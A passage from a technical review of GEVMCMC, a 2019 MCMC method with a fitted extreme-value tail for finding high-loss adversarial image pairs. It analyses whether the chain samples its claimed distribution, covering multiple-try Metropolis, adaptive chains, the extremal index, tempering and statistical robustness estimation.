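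Another concern with searching the whole input space is that most of it is noise that a deployed model may never receive. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests only meaningful inputs, which it describes with probabilistic programs. It estimates robustness by sampling and gives a statistical guarantee rather than a proof. Restricting the inputs this way also supplies a distribution over them, which the 2019 problem lacks.

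### Later work

Almost no later work seems to build directly on GEVMCMC. Hu's doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning Techniques for Rare Failure Detection in Analog and Mixed-Signal Verification* (2021), reprints the work as a chapter with the same tables and no new experiments. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the method or a version of it without the GEV distribution.

The dissertation's other chapters look for rare failures in electronic circuits, a closely related search problem. The high-dimensional searches in those chapters use Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the function from the points tested so far and uses it to choose the next ones. In one example, a voltage regulator with 60 varying parameters failed if a current exceeded 11.0 milliamperes. The largest value in 330,000 random simulations was 10.8 milliamperes. A search that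 first trained a neural network to identify 26 important features found a failure at simulation 621. Hu made the search easier by reducing its dimension and did not fit an extreme-value distribution.

Other researchers have attacked networks with random walks without fitting a GEV distribution. *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (2020) uses a form of MCMC that makes long moves guided by gradients. *SA-FGSM* uses simulated annealing to escape PGD's local maxima. This is a random search over the allowed changes that accepts fewer steps that make the attack worse as a temperature falls. The method then finishes with a gradient step. Simulated annealing is a natural baseline for testing what the fitted tail adds, because a temperature schedule is much simpler than refitting three GEV parameters every round.

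## What distribution the 2019 chain samples

Hu and colleagues state that the distribution GEVMCMC samples converges to the fitted GEV distribution. If that were true, the chain's losses would be a sample of block maxima, which a researcher could use to estimate how large such maxima usually get. The derivations below test this claim and are original unless a source is cited. We treat a pair of images as a single input $x$ with loss $L(x)$, and write $p$ for the fitted GEV density.

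### Density over losses and density over inputs

The chain moves among inputs, although the GEV distribution describes losses. A correct Metropolis-Hastings chain with $p(L(x))$ in its acceptance ratio visits each input in proportion to $p(L(x))$, so how often it visits a particular loss also depends on how many inputs have that loss. Suppose 1,000 inputs have a loss of 1 and 10 have a loss of 2, and $p$ gives these losses weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The total weights are then 100 and 9, so the chain is at a loss of 1 for 92 per cent of the time, even though $p$ gives that loss only 10 per cent of the weight.

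In general, the losses the chain visits have a density proportional to $p(l)\,g(l)$, where $g(l)$ is the volume of inputs per unit of loss near $l$. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives the same relation for language models. Its target distribution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, so the density of rewards is multiplied by the same factor, up to normalization. To make the losses follow $p$ itself, the chain would have to weight each input by $p(L(x))/g(L(x))$, which requires knowing $g$. Flat-histogram methods estimate $g$ directly, but GEVMCMC does not.

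The volume can vary enormously. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many images produce each output of a small network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. The most common output, near −55, came from about $e^{2000}$ times as many images as −20, the lowest output for real digits. This estimate is rough, since the same run gave a factor of $e^{5500}$ for the rarest outputs, which is impossible because there are only about $e^{4347}$ such images.

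A smooth peak shows how far the volume can shift the losses. The share of inputs within $t$ of the maximum loss $L^*$ grows as $t^{d/2}$, as in de Haan's problem, so $g$ grows as $t^{d/2-1}$. With a Gumbel fit and $z=(l-\mu)/\sigma$, the density of visited losses is proportional to

$$t^{\,d/2-1}\exp\left(-z-e^{-z}\right),\qquad t=L^*-l.$$

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives the most likely loss:

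$$e^{-z}=1+\left(\frac d2-1\right)\frac{\sigma}{t}.$$

Without the volume term, the solution would be $z=0$, the mode of the fitted distribution. The table gives the solution when the most likely loss is 20σ below the maximum.

| Dimension d | Most likely loss, relative to the fitted mode | Chance that a draw from the fitted Gumbel is this low |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.2σ | 30% |
| 100 | −1.2σ | 3% |
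| 784 | −3.0σ | 1 in 800 million |
| 3,072 | −4.4σ | 2 in 10³⁴ |

For a 784-pixel image, a correct chain would therefore spend most of its time at losses that the fitted distribution almost never produces. The shift is only a few scale units because the Gumbel density falls extremely fast below its mode. GEVMCMC also chooses a sign for every pixel of the difference between the two images. Few combinations of signs give a high loss, so this choice would lower the typical loss further.

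The exponent $d/2$ assumes that the loss curves downwards in every direction. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives the corresponding exponent for a minimum of the training loss as half the number of weights, assuming that the loss curves upwards in every direction. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), real networks don't have such simple minima, so the volume of good weights around them scales differently. The same may be true of inputs. If only ten directions affect the loss, the first row of the table applies and the shift hardly matters.

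The published algorithm also doesn't keep the pixels of the pair's centre within their allowed range. On an unbounded input space, the weights $p(L(x))$ can add up to infinity, in which case the chain has no probability distribution to converge to.

### The best of 59 candidates

GEVMCMC draws $B=59$ candidates and keeps the one with the largest loss. Let $F_x(l)$ be the probability that a single draw from $q(x,\cdot)$ has a loss of at most $l$. Any of the $B$ draws can be the best, and the other $B-1$ must then have lower losses, so the candidate that the algorithm keeps has density

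$$B\,q(x,y)\,F_x(L(y))^{B-1}.$$

*Sample, Don't Search* derives the same formula for the best of $n$ language-model answers. A Metropolis-Hastings chain that uses this candidate needs the full density in its acceptance ratio:

$$\frac{p(L(y))}{p(L(x))}\cdot\frac{q(y,x)}{q(x,y)}\cdot\left[\frac{F_y(L(x))}{F_x(L(y))}\right]^{B-1}.$$

GEVMCMC leaves out the last factor. The proof that Roberts and Rosenthal give for detailed balance covers a chain that draws one candidate from $q$ and tests it. For GEVMCMC, the same calculation gives

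$$\frac{\text{traffic from }x\text{ to }y}{\text{traffic from }y\text{ to }x}=\left[\frac{F_x(L(y))}{F_y(L(x))}\right]^{B-1},$$

where detailed balance would require a ratio of 1. Suppose $y$ has the higher loss, a draw from $x$ falls below $L(y)$ with probability 0.98, and a draw from $y$ falls below $L(x)$ with probability 0.90. The ratio is then $(0.98/0.90)^{58}$, or about 140. Choosing the best candidate pushes the chain strongly towards higher losses, and the published acceptance rule does nothing to cancel that push.

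If the proposal is the same everywhere, so that $F$ doesn't depend on the current input, the chain samples inputs with a density proportional to $p(L(x))\,F(L(x))^{B-1}$, because detailed balance holds for that density. If the proposal is also uniform over the input space and $p$ is the exact density of the block maxima, the visited losses have a density proportional to $p(l)^2$. For a Gumbel distribution, this density has the same mode as $p$ but a standard deviation 37 per cent smaller. Accepting every candidate would reproduce $p$ exactly, because the best of $B$ independent draws is already a block maximum. In GEVMCMC the proposal depends on the current pair, and no such formula is available.

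The $q$ terms cause a separate problem. Every pair that GEVMCMC proposes differs by exactly ε in every pixel, but a pair from the G-PGD warm-up usually won't. If even one pixel of the warm-up pair differs by less than ε, the proposal could never produce that pair, so the reverse density $q(y,x)$ is zero and the published rule rejects every candidate. Since the loss on MNIST did rise after the warm-up, Hu and colleagues' code presumably calculated the ratio differently.

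Even after a first move, the $q$ terms could easily outweigh the fitted tail. Each additional pixel at which the old difference disagrees with the gradient at the new pair divides the acceptance ratio by 19 on MNIST and by 99 on CIFAR10. Ten additional disagreements on MNIST would divide it by about 6 trillion, while moving from the mode of a Gumbel distribution to 3σ below it changes the density by a factor of only about 10 million. Unless the signs of the gradient are very stable, the acceptance decision would depend mostly on the $q$ terms.

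### Repair by multiple-try Metropolis

Statisticians already have a correct way to choose among several candidates, called multiple-try Metropolis, which Liu, Liang and Wong published in 2000. *Convergence Rate of Multiple-try Metropolis Independent sampler* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. From the current input $x$, draw $B$ candidates from $q(x,\cdot)$ and give each a positive weight.
2. Choose one candidate $y$ with probability proportional to its weight.
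3. Draw $B-1$ new points from $q(y,\cdot)$ and add $x$, which makes a second block of $B$.
4. Accept $y$ with a probability equal to the total weight of the first block divided by that of the second, or 1 if that is smaller.

When the proposal is symmetric, the weights can be the target densities. Suppose three candidates have weights 1, 2 and 7, and the algorithm chooses the last as $y$. If the two new points have weights 6 and 8, and $x$ has weight 2, the acceptance probability is (1 + 2 + 7)/(6 + 8 + 2) = 10/16. The second block corrects for the advantage $y$ gained from being chosen out of several candidates.

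Martino and Read (2012), in *On the flexibility of the design of Multiple Try Metropolis schemes*, prove detailed balance for a more general rule, with acceptance probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{\pi(y)\,q(y,x)}{\pi(x)\,q(x,y)}\cdot\frac{W_x}{W_y}\right\}.$$

Here $W_y$ is the probability of choosing $y$ from the first block, and $W_x$ is the probability of choosing $x$ from the second. Their rule allows any bounded, positive weights, such as $e^{L/\tau}$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the algorithm chooses the best candidate almost every time, as GEVMCMC does. In the limit, $W_y$ is 1, and $W_x$ is 1 if $x$ has the largest loss in the second block and 0 otherwise. The chain must therefore stay at $x$ whenever any of the 58 new points around $y$ has a higher loss than $x$.

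In the earlier example, all 58 new points fall below $L(x)$ with probability $0.90^{58}$, or 0.2 per cent. With this correction, a chain that always picks the best of 59 points would hardly ever move to a higher loss. A larger $\tau$ would make it move more often.

The correction would nearly double the number of pairs per round, from 59 to 117. If the weights depend only on the loss, though, the chain requires fewer gradients, because it uses $q$ only for the current pair and the chosen candidate. *Mad Props* (2026) proves a version for very general spaces, with the 2000 rule as a special case.

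Another approach is to estimate the missing factor. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models whose users can sample answers but not see their probabilities. It shows that the density of the best of $N$ answers, relative to a single answer, depends only on the answer's rank, which users can estimate from fresh draws. $F_x$ and $F_y$ could be estimated the same way, but using noisy estimates in the acceptance ratio would generally make the chain only approximately correct.

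A correct sampler would have little reason to use 59 candidates per step. Pozza and Zanella (2024), in *On the fundamental limitations of multiproposal Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*, prove that $K$ candidates per step can speed up convergence by at most a factor of $K$, so there is no gain unless a computer evaluates them in parallel. For log-concave target densities and random-walk proposals, the gain is at most of order $(\ln K)^2$ even in parallel. *Analysis of Multiple-try Metropolis via Poincaré inequalities* (2025) finds that, for one common version of the method, a standard measure of convergence speed falls to zero as the number of candidates grows. These results concern convergence to a target distribution, and a search for one very high loss might still benefit from many candidates per step.

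### Rejected improvements

Even a chain that sampled the GEV distribution correctly would sometimes reject a better candidate, because the GEV density usually falls beyond its mode. Under a Gumbel fit, the density is $e^{-1}/\sigma$ at $\mu$ and $e^{-2-e^{-2}}/\sigma$ at $\mu+2\sigma$. With the other factors equal, the chain accepts a move from $\mu$ to $\mu+2\sigma$ with probability

$$e^{-1-e^{-2}}\approx0.32.$$

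The chain accepts a move from $\mu$ to $\mu+5\sigma$ with probability 0.02, but it always accepts the reverse move.

Far above the mode, the Gumbel density is almost proportional to $e^{-l/\sigma}$, whereas simulated annealing at temperature $T$ uses weights of $e^{l/T}$. GEVMCMC's rule there is therefore the same as annealing at temperature $\sigma$ to find a *minimum*. A finite endpoint doesn't fix this when $\xi$ is between −1 and 0, because the density falls to zero at the endpoint and the target gives no weight to the worst loss that the fit predicts. The density rises all the way to the endpoint only when $\xi$ is −1 or less, which for a smooth interior peak requires at most two dimensions.

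A sampler of block maxima should behave this way, since most block maxima are close to the mode, but this behavior hinders a search for the largest loss. An easy fix would be to replace the density with the fitted distribution function $G$, which never decreases. With the other factors equal, the chain would then accept every increase in loss, and would accept a fall from $\mu+2\sigma$ to $\mu$ with probability 0.42.

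### Fitting a GEV distribution to the top losses

The GEV distribution describes the largest value from each of many blocks, but GEVMCMC fits it to the $k$ largest losses in its whole history. Those losses are exceedances over a threshold, which follow a different distribution. For exponential draws, the density of the excesses is highest at the threshold and falls from there, whereas a Gumbel density peaks above the threshold.

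For a large sample of exponential excesses with a mean of 1, the best-fitting Gumbel distribution has $\mu=0.59$ and $\sigma=0.62$, although the maxima of such draws have a scale of 1. The fitted distribution gives a probability of 0.0008 of exceeding the threshold by more than 5, about an eighth of the true 0.0067. If $\xi$ is estimated as well, the likelihood increases as $\xi$ rises above zero, so the fitted tail is heavy even though the true tail is exponential.

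The misfit also affects the search. In this example, 55 per cent of the excesses lie above the fitted mode, so the acceptance rule penalises improvements once the loss passes roughly the middle of the top $k$ losses.

The generalized Pareto distribution is the natural choice for the excesses in a single history. Another option is the $r$-largest model, which extends the block-maxima method to the $r$ largest values of a block, $y_1\ge\dots\ge y_r$. *Parameter estimation for the generalized extreme value distribution* (2024) describes the model, whose joint density is

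$$\exp\left\{-s_r^{-1/\xi}\right\}\prod_{j=1}^{r}\frac{1}{\sigma}\,s_j^{-1/\xi-1},\qquad s_j=1+\xi\,\frac{y_j-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

With $r=1$ this is the GEV density. For larger $r$, the exponential factor still appears only once, for the smallest of the $r$ values. GEVMCMC's likelihood includes such a factor for each of the $k$ losses, as if each were the maximum of its own block. According to *Automated Selection of r for the r Largest Order Statistics Approach* (2016), statisticians use the model when they have several top values from each of many blocks, and choosing a threshold in one sample is a related but different problem.

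GEVMCMC could also fit the GEV distribution to the largest loss from each round, a true block maximum that it already computes. Blocks of 59 might be large enough, since *Sample, Don't Search* found that the maximum of 32 or more normal draws was close to Gumbel-distributed. All these likelihoods assume that the draws come from one distribution, but GEVMCMC's history mixes pairs that G-PGD has pushed to high losses with candidates from a proposal that changes whenever the chain moves.

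### A target that moves with the search

Each new fit also changes the distribution the chain is supposed to sample. *Convergence of adaptive and interacting Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (Fort, Moulines and Priouret, 2011) proves that chains of this kind converge under certain conditions. The changes to the transition rule must shrink to zero fast enough for the chain to adjust to them, and the stationary distributions of the successive rules must converge to the intended target.

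GEVMCMC would not settle on a distribution of block maxima. If the chain kept exploring the whole input space with $k$ fixed, its history would eventually contain $k$ losses arbitrarily close to the maximum, and the fitted distribution would shrink to a spike there. If the chain got stuck in one region, the fit would narrow around the highest losses in that region. In the 2019 experiments, the chain ran for only 70 or 90 rounds after the warm-up, too few to infer much about the results from either limit.

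Over such a short run, refitting probably helps the search. A high loss enters the top $k$ even if the chain rejects the pair, and it raises the fitted mode. A loss that the rule penalised in one round may therefore be close to the mode a few rounds later.

### GEVMCMC as a search heuristic

The best defence of GEVMCMC is that a search for bad inputs doesn't need a correct stationary distribution. Some of the errors described above help the search. Leaving out the correction for picking the best of 59 favours moves to higher loss, and refitting raises the target as the search finds higher losses.

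On this reading, most of Hu and colleagues' experimental findings still hold. The pairs exist and have the reported losses, adversarial training on local attacks does not remove them, and GEVMCMC's average losses are higher in most settings. The claim of convergence does not hold, so the visited losses are not a sample from an extreme-value distribution. Hu and colleagues attribute the method's performance to its "probabilistic nature". That explanation remains possible, but it isn't specific to the GEV distribution, because a random search without a fitted tail is also probabilistic.

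A fair test against simulated annealing would isolate the acceptance rule by starting both methods from the same warm-up pairs and using the same proposal with blocks of 59. It should also include an annealing run with one candidate per step and as many steps as the same computation allows, because large blocks may not be worth the computation they use.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks under rules that would suit this test. It capped the total number of forward and backward passes through the network and scored each attack on the best adversarial input it found, even if the attack later moved to a worse one. Whoever runs the test would also need to tune $k$ and the temperature schedule with equal effort, on images left out of the final comparison.

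The main result should compare the best loss the two methods reach from each start. The 100 starts in the 2019 experiments are enough to detect only a large difference. Reliably detecting that one method does better from 55 per cent of starts would take about 800 starts.

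## Burn-in, mixing and maxima taken from a dependent chain

Even with a fixed target and a correct acceptance rule, GEVMCMC would not produce the independent draws that the GEV likelihood assumes. Its states depend on each other and on the starting point, which can badly distort an estimate of the tail but matters much less in a search for a single bad input.

### The extremal index

Let $F(u)$ be the probability that one state of a settled chain has a loss of at most $u$, and let $M_n$ be the largest loss in $n$ successive states. For independent draws, $M_n$ is at most $u$ with probability $F(u)^n$. For a dependent sequence with extremal index θ, the corresponding formula for large $n$ and high $u$ is

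$$\Pr(M_n\le u)\approx F(u)^{n\theta}.$$

The maximum of $n$ dependent states therefore behaves like the maximum of $n\theta$ independent draws. For example, if a sequence records every independent draw twice in a row, its $n$ entries contain $n/2$ separate draws, so θ is 1/2.

The reciprocal of the index, $1/\theta$, is also the average number of high values in a cluster, which is two here because high values in this sequence come in pairs. *Extremal Indices, Geometric Ergodicity of Markov Chains, and MCMC* (Roberts, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2006) explains that if one independent draw in $n$ exceeds some high level, the chain needs about $n/\theta$ steps on average to exceed it for the first time.

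Roberts and colleagues worked out θ for random-walk Metropolis chains on a line, and found that it depends on the tail of the target.

| Tail of the target | Example | θ | Time to reach an extreme level, compared with independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinner than exponential | Normal | 1/2 | Twice as long |
| Exponential | Density $e^{-x}$ | Between 0 and 1/2 | More than twice as long |
| Long | Student t, Pareto | 0 | An order of magnitude longer, with no limit to the ratio |

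The value of 1/2 arises because a chain above a very high level $u$ has an even chance of dropping below it at each step. When a thin-tailed density falls steeply, a chain above $u$ is almost certainly only just above it. Half of the proposals go up, to a far lower density, so the chain rejects them and stays where it is. The other half go down, to a higher density, so the chain accepts them and drops below $u$. The chain therefore spends an average of two successive states above $u$, just as a fair coin takes an average of two tosses to land tails.

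With an exponential tail, the typical excess over $u$ doesn't shrink as $u$ rises, and the chain accepts some upward steps. It behaves like a random walk that drifts downwards, and may return above $u$ several times before leaving for good. For the density $e^{-x}$ and steps drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, Roberts and colleagues' formula gives a θ of roughly 0.09, or about 11 high values per cluster.

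With a long tail, the typical excess over $u$ grows without limit as $u$ rises, but the chain's steps don't grow. The chain therefore takes longer and longer to fall back below $u$, so the clusters grow without limit and θ is zero.

These theorems concern a chain's position in one dimension, whereas an attack follows the loss of an image with many pixels. A bounded loss rules out the long-tailed case, but slow movement can still cause severe clustering at any level a run can reach. For a standard normal target in 784 dimensions and a loss that depends on one coordinate, a diffusion approximation with the best random-walk step size gives an effective θ of about 0.007 at three standard deviations above the mean. A thousand steps would then be equivalent to about seven independent draws. The limit of 1/2 would apply only at levels far too high for any run to reach.

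### The effect on a fitted tail

Suppose θ is 1/2 and each block contains 1,000 states of the chain. The block maxima then behave like maxima of 500 independent draws. If the independent maxima would follow a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale σ, raising that distribution to the power θ gives

$$\exp\left\{-\theta e^{-(x-\mu)/\sigma}\right\}=\exp\left\{-e^{-(x-\mu-\sigma\ln\theta)/\sigma}\right\}.$$

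The scale stays the same and the location shifts by $\sigma\ln\theta$, so it falls by 0.69σ when θ = 1/2 and by 2.4σ when θ = 0.09. If single states follow the exponential distribution with mean 1 and θ = 1/2, the location for blocks of 1,000 falls from 6.9 to 6.2.

For other shapes, the scale becomes $\sigma\theta^{\xi}$ and the location becomes $\mu+\sigma(\theta^{\xi}-1)/\xi$. The shape $\xi$ and the endpoint $\mu-\sigma/\xi$ don't change. In large samples, dependence therefore doesn't bias a fitted endpoint, although it does make it noisier.

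Someone who fits block maxima from a chain and treats the states as independent will underestimate the probability that a single state exceeds a high level. The estimate will be $\theta$ times the true probability, where $\theta$ is the extremal index. To correct this, they can find the level that a state exceeds with probability $p$ by solving $G(x)=(1-p)^{n\theta}$ instead of $G(x)=(1-p)^n$, where $G$ is the fitted distribution of the block maxima and $n$ is the block length.

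Dependence in the chain harms fits to the largest values of a whole run more, because many of those values can come from one cluster. In GEVMCMC, if the history counts a pair again after each rejection, a single high loss could fill several of the $k$ places in the fit and make the fitted scale too small.

### Warm-up and burn-in

The warm-up in GEVMCMC is a gradient attack that moves the starting pair to a high loss, although many guides to MCMC use "warm-up" and "burn-in" for the same early phase. Hu and colleagues used no burn-in, so their 10,000 pairs per attack include the pairs from the warm-up.

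Keeping every sample makes sense in a search, since the worst pair may appear at any time. When estimating the tail, however, a gradient warm-up makes burn-in more important, because the attack may leave the chain at a loss far above the typical value under its target distribution. A correct chain would then drift down for many steps, and until it settled, both its average loss and its largest losses would be too high.

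In a very long run, the starting point stops affecting the maximum. Jakubowski and Truszczyński (2018), in *Quenched phantom distribution functions for Markov chains*, prove this by comparing two copies of a chain, one started at a fixed point and one from the stationary distribution. The copies eventually meet and then move together. They meet after finitely many steps, so a long enough run will exceed any maximum reached before then. For bounded values, the proof excludes starting points from which the chain can exceed the upper limit of the stationary distribution. A run of 100 rounds that begins with a gradient attack has a similar problem, because its highest loss may well come from the first few rounds.

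### Chains that learn from their own history

GEVMCMC refits its target to losses the chain has already found, so the chain's next move depends on its past as well as its current state. Statisticians call such a chain adaptive. Most adaptive samplers keep the target fixed and tune only the proposal, but even this tuning can prevent convergence.

Roberts and Rosenthal (2005), in *Coupling and Ergodicity of Adaptive MCMC*, give an example with four positions in a line. The target distribution gives the first position probability $\varepsilon$ and the second $\varepsilon^3$, and splits the rest equally between the other two. The chain proposes a random position at most two places away if it accepted the previous proposal, and at most one place away if it rejected it. With either range fixed, the chain would converge. But when the adaptive chain is at position 1 with the short range, it can propose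 only position 2, which it nearly always rejects, or a position beyond the end, which it always rejects. Its chance of leaving is therefore $\varepsilon^2/2$ per step. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, leaving takes 20,000 steps on average, and the chain spends about 95 per cent of its time at position 1, which has a target probability of 1 per cent.

Roberts and Rosenthal prove that an adaptive chain converges to its target under two conditions:

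- **Diminishing adaptation.** The change in the transition rule from one step to the next shrinks to zero in probability, even at the position where the change is largest.
- **Containment.** If the tuning were frozen at any time, the number of further steps needed to get close to the target would stay bounded in probability throughout the run.

In the example, it is enough to change the range with a probability that shrinks to zero. The tuning need not settle on a final value. Containment is sufficient but not necessary, as *The Containment Condition and AdapFail algorithms* (2013) shows. It can be hard to verify, and *Ergodicity of an Adaptive MCMC Sampler under a Probability Bound* (2026) replaces both conditions with ones that are easier to check from the samples and the tuning parameters.

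The 2005 theorem also requires every version of the transition rule to have the same target. GEVMCMC violates this requirement whenever it refits, so it would also need the successive targets to converge, as in the theory of Fort, Moulines and Priouret. The simplest solution is to stop refitting. Roberts and Rosenthal prove that a chain that stops adapting after a finite time converges if each fixed version of it would. GEVMCMC could fit its distribution in a first phase, freeze it, discard the losses from that phase and then start sampling. The chain would then have a fixed target, though the frozen distribution could still be a poor choice.

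### The number of steps in high dimensions

A random walk needs more steps as the number of pixels grows. If its steps are too large, the chain rejects nearly every proposal because the density there is much lower, and if they are too small, it accepts nearly everything but hardly moves. Roberts and Rosenthal's 2004 survey gives the best step size for a target with $d$ independent, identically distributed coordinates, once the chain has reached its stationary distribution. The variance of the step in each coordinate should be proportional to $1/d$, and the number of steps needed then grows in proportion to $d$. For Langevin algorithms, which shift each proposal along the gradient of the log density, the number of steps grows only as $d^{1/3}$, and the best acceptance rate is about 57 per cent.

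For a standard normal target, the best step for a random walk has a standard deviation of $2.38/\sqrt d$ per coordinate. With this step, the survey's formula for the speed of the chain gives the following figures for this target.

| | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of one image | 784 | 3,072 |
| Steps for the correlation of a coordinate to fall to 37 per cent | 1,200 | 4,600 |
| Steps worth one independent draw when averaging a coordinate | 2,400 | 9,300 |
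| Rounds of the chain in the 2019 experiments | 90 | 70 |

Even if testing 59 candidates per round sped up convergence by the maximum factor of 59, 90 rounds on MNIST would be equivalent to about two independent draws, and 70 rounds on CIFAR10 to about half of one. The comparison is rough because the GEVMCMC target is far from normal and the chain takes larger steps along the gradient. But these numbers are so small that the 2019 runs almost certainly ended long before the chain could have covered its target.

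### Separate peaks and tempering

The scaling with dimension assumes the chain has no valleys to cross. Zhang, Liang and Charikar (2017), in *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, cite a bound for Langevin diffusion, stated here for minimising a function. The time to leave a basin of depth $h$ is at least exponential in $h/T$, where the temperature $T$ sets the amount of noise. Doubling the depth can therefore square the waiting time.

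Tuning the proposal as the chain runs does not solve this problem. A single chain learns only from the regions it has visited, so it may adjust its steps to one peak and become even less likely to leave it. Craiu, Rosenthal and Yang point out in *Learn From Thy Neighbor* that standard adaptive samplers perform poorly on targets with several peaks, and they propose adapting several chains in parallel.

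Tempering makes the valleys shallower by replacing the target $\pi$ with $\pi^\beta$ for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. In the earlier toy target with seven positions and a valley of weight 0.01, the chain takes about 48,000 steps on average to get from the left peak to the right one. Setting $\beta = 1/2$ reduces this to about 670 steps, and $\beta = 1/4$ reduces it to about 100.

A flattened chain samples the wrong distribution, so parallel tempering runs several chains at once, with β ranging from 1 down to a small value. From time to time it proposes that two chains swap positions. If the chain with $\beta_1$ is at $x$ and the chain with $\beta_2$ is at $y$, it accepts the swap with probability

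$$\min\left\{1,\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(x)}\right)^{\beta_1-\beta_2}\right\}.$$

This rule preserves the target distribution of every chain. The flatter chains cross regions of low probability, and swaps pass the states they reach to the chain with β = 1, which supplies the sample.

Tempering is harder in high dimensions. The number of chains it needs grows with the dimension, because neighbouring chains must overlap enough for swaps to succeed. A high but very narrow peak is also hard to find at any temperature, because it takes up almost none of the space the flattened chains explore.

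### Whether fast mixing helps a search

Some theory appears to favour sampling over optimisation even in high dimensions. In *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018) study functions that are bowl-shaped outside a ball of fixed radius and irregular inside it. They prove that a Langevin chain can sample from the matching distribution in a number of steps roughly proportional to the dimension, whereas any optimisation method in a broad class can need exponentially many steps to find the minimum. *Sharp convergence rates for Langevin dynamics in the nonconvex setting* (2018) gives a bound that also grows in proportion to the dimension, and one for a version with momentum that grows only with its square root. Both papers' bounds also grow exponentially with the square of the ball's radius.

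The functions that are hard to optimise have exponentially many small pockets inside the ball, and only one contains the minimum, so an optimiser has to search them one by one. A sampler is fast because it doesn't have to find the right pocket. In high dimensions the whole ball holds little of the probability, so a chain can match the distribution closely without ever visiting the minimum.

Ma and colleagues show that sampling loses its advantage when the goal is to find the minimum. The temperature must then fall in proportion to $1/d$ so that most of the target's probability lies near the minimum, and at that temperature their bound on the number of Langevin steps is exponential in the dimension. Their clustering experiment does not show an advantage at finding the minimum either. Langevin sampling needed fewer than 1,500 gradient evaluations in 32 dimensions, while a standard optimiser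 needed too many to measure in 10 or more dimensions. But the sampler was used to estimate averages, which is easier in this setting than the optimiser's task of finding the best parameters.

Fast mixing can still help a search that doesn't need the exact maximum. A chain that mixes well will soon find a group of bad inputs that holds a substantial share of the target distribution's probability, but it may not find a single isolated bad input quickly.

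A chain that mixes slowly may still be a good search method, because a search only needs to visit a bad input once. Zhang and colleagues therefore study the hitting time, the number of steps before a chain first enters a chosen set. They analyse a noisy gradient method that returns the best point it has visited, and show that it can reach an approximate local minimum in polynomial time even when mixing takes exponentially long. The method also escapes shallow local minima, meaning those that would disappear if the function changed by about the size of the temperature. In an attack that maximises a loss, noise can carry the search past small dips that would stop PGD. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the search will cross a deep valley to a higher peak.

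### Checks for a chain that estimates a tail

A search does not need burn-in, convergence statistics or an estimate of θ, but it should still use several starting points. The following checks matter when the losses are used as a sample. A 2026 study applies similar checks to chains over text.

The chains should start from widely dispersed points, including some at low loss. If every chain begins with the same gradient attack, the chains may agree only because the attack took them all to similar places. The usual measure of agreement is the Gelman-Rubin statistic. If $W$ is the average variance within a chain and $V$ is the variance of the chains' averages, then for long chains

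$$\hat R\approx\sqrt{1+\frac{V}{W}}.$$

Two chains with average losses of 10 and 12, each with a standard deviation of 1, give $V=2$ and a statistic of 1.7, well above the common limit of 1.01. For a tail estimate, the statistic should also be computed for the share of states above a high threshold, because chains can have the same average loss but different tails. Chains on separate peaks of equal height would match on both measures, so the statistic should also be computed for some feature of the images.

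The effective sample size measures how many independent draws would give an equally precise average. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between losses $k$ steps apart, it is

$$\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_k}.$$

The effective sample size cannot replace an estimate of θ, which describes clustering only among high values. A one-dimensional Metropolis chain with a normal target has θ = 1/2 for any fixed step size, but very small steps can make its effective sample size tiny. Such steps can also make clustering at the thresholds used in the fit much worse than in the high-threshold limit, so θ should be estimated at those thresholds.

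Markovich (2015), in *Extremes Control of Complex Systems With Applications to Social Networks*, uses an estimator by Ferro and Segers that needs only the gaps $T_1,\dots,T_{N-1}$ between the $N$ times at which a sequence exceeds a threshold. When at least one gap is longer than two steps, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{2\left(\sum(T_i-1)\right)^2}{(N-1)\sum(T_i-1)(T_i-2)},$$

or 1 if that is smaller. Clustering produces many short gaps and a few very long ones, which increases the sum in the denominator and lowers the estimate. The result depends on the threshold, so Markovich looks for a range of thresholds over which it is stable. For the number of contacts of each person in a network of Enron emails, this gave a θ of about 0.22.

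Declustering deals with the dependence before the fit. One common rule puts two high losses in the same cluster unless at least $r$ successive states between them are below the threshold. The analyst keeps only the largest loss in each cluster and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. If 200 high losses form 25 clusters, the extremal index θ is about 0.125, and the standard error of the shape parameter ξ is nearly three times what 200 independent excesses would give. The choice of $r$ is partly arbitrary, so the analyst should repeat the fit with several values.

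Declustering would leave very little data from runs as short as the 2019 ones, since all the high losses from one start might belong to a single cluster. With 100 separately chosen starts, it is safer to take the largest loss from each, which gives 100 nearly independent maxima. A tail fitted to these maxima would predict how large the losses might get in new chains of the same length, but not in the same chains if they ran longer.

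## 2018 to 2023: sampling rare image failures without a fitted tail

Fitting a tail to a chain's losses requires nearly independent maxima and assuming that the fitted shape continues beyond the data. A separate line of work also uses Markov chains but doesn't fit a tail. It samples in stages until it reaches the failures, and measures how much of the input space they occupy.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, introduced an early and influential method of this kind. They ask how often a random change to an input makes a network fail. If the network puts the original image in class $c$, they score a changed image $x$ by

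$$s(x)=\max_{i\neq c}\,\bigl(z_i(x)-z_c(x)\bigr),$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The score acts as a loss, since larger is worse, and the label changes once it passes zero. When the random changes are uniform over the allowed cube, the failure probability is the fraction of the cube's volume in which $s(x)\ge 0$.

### Raising the threshold in stages

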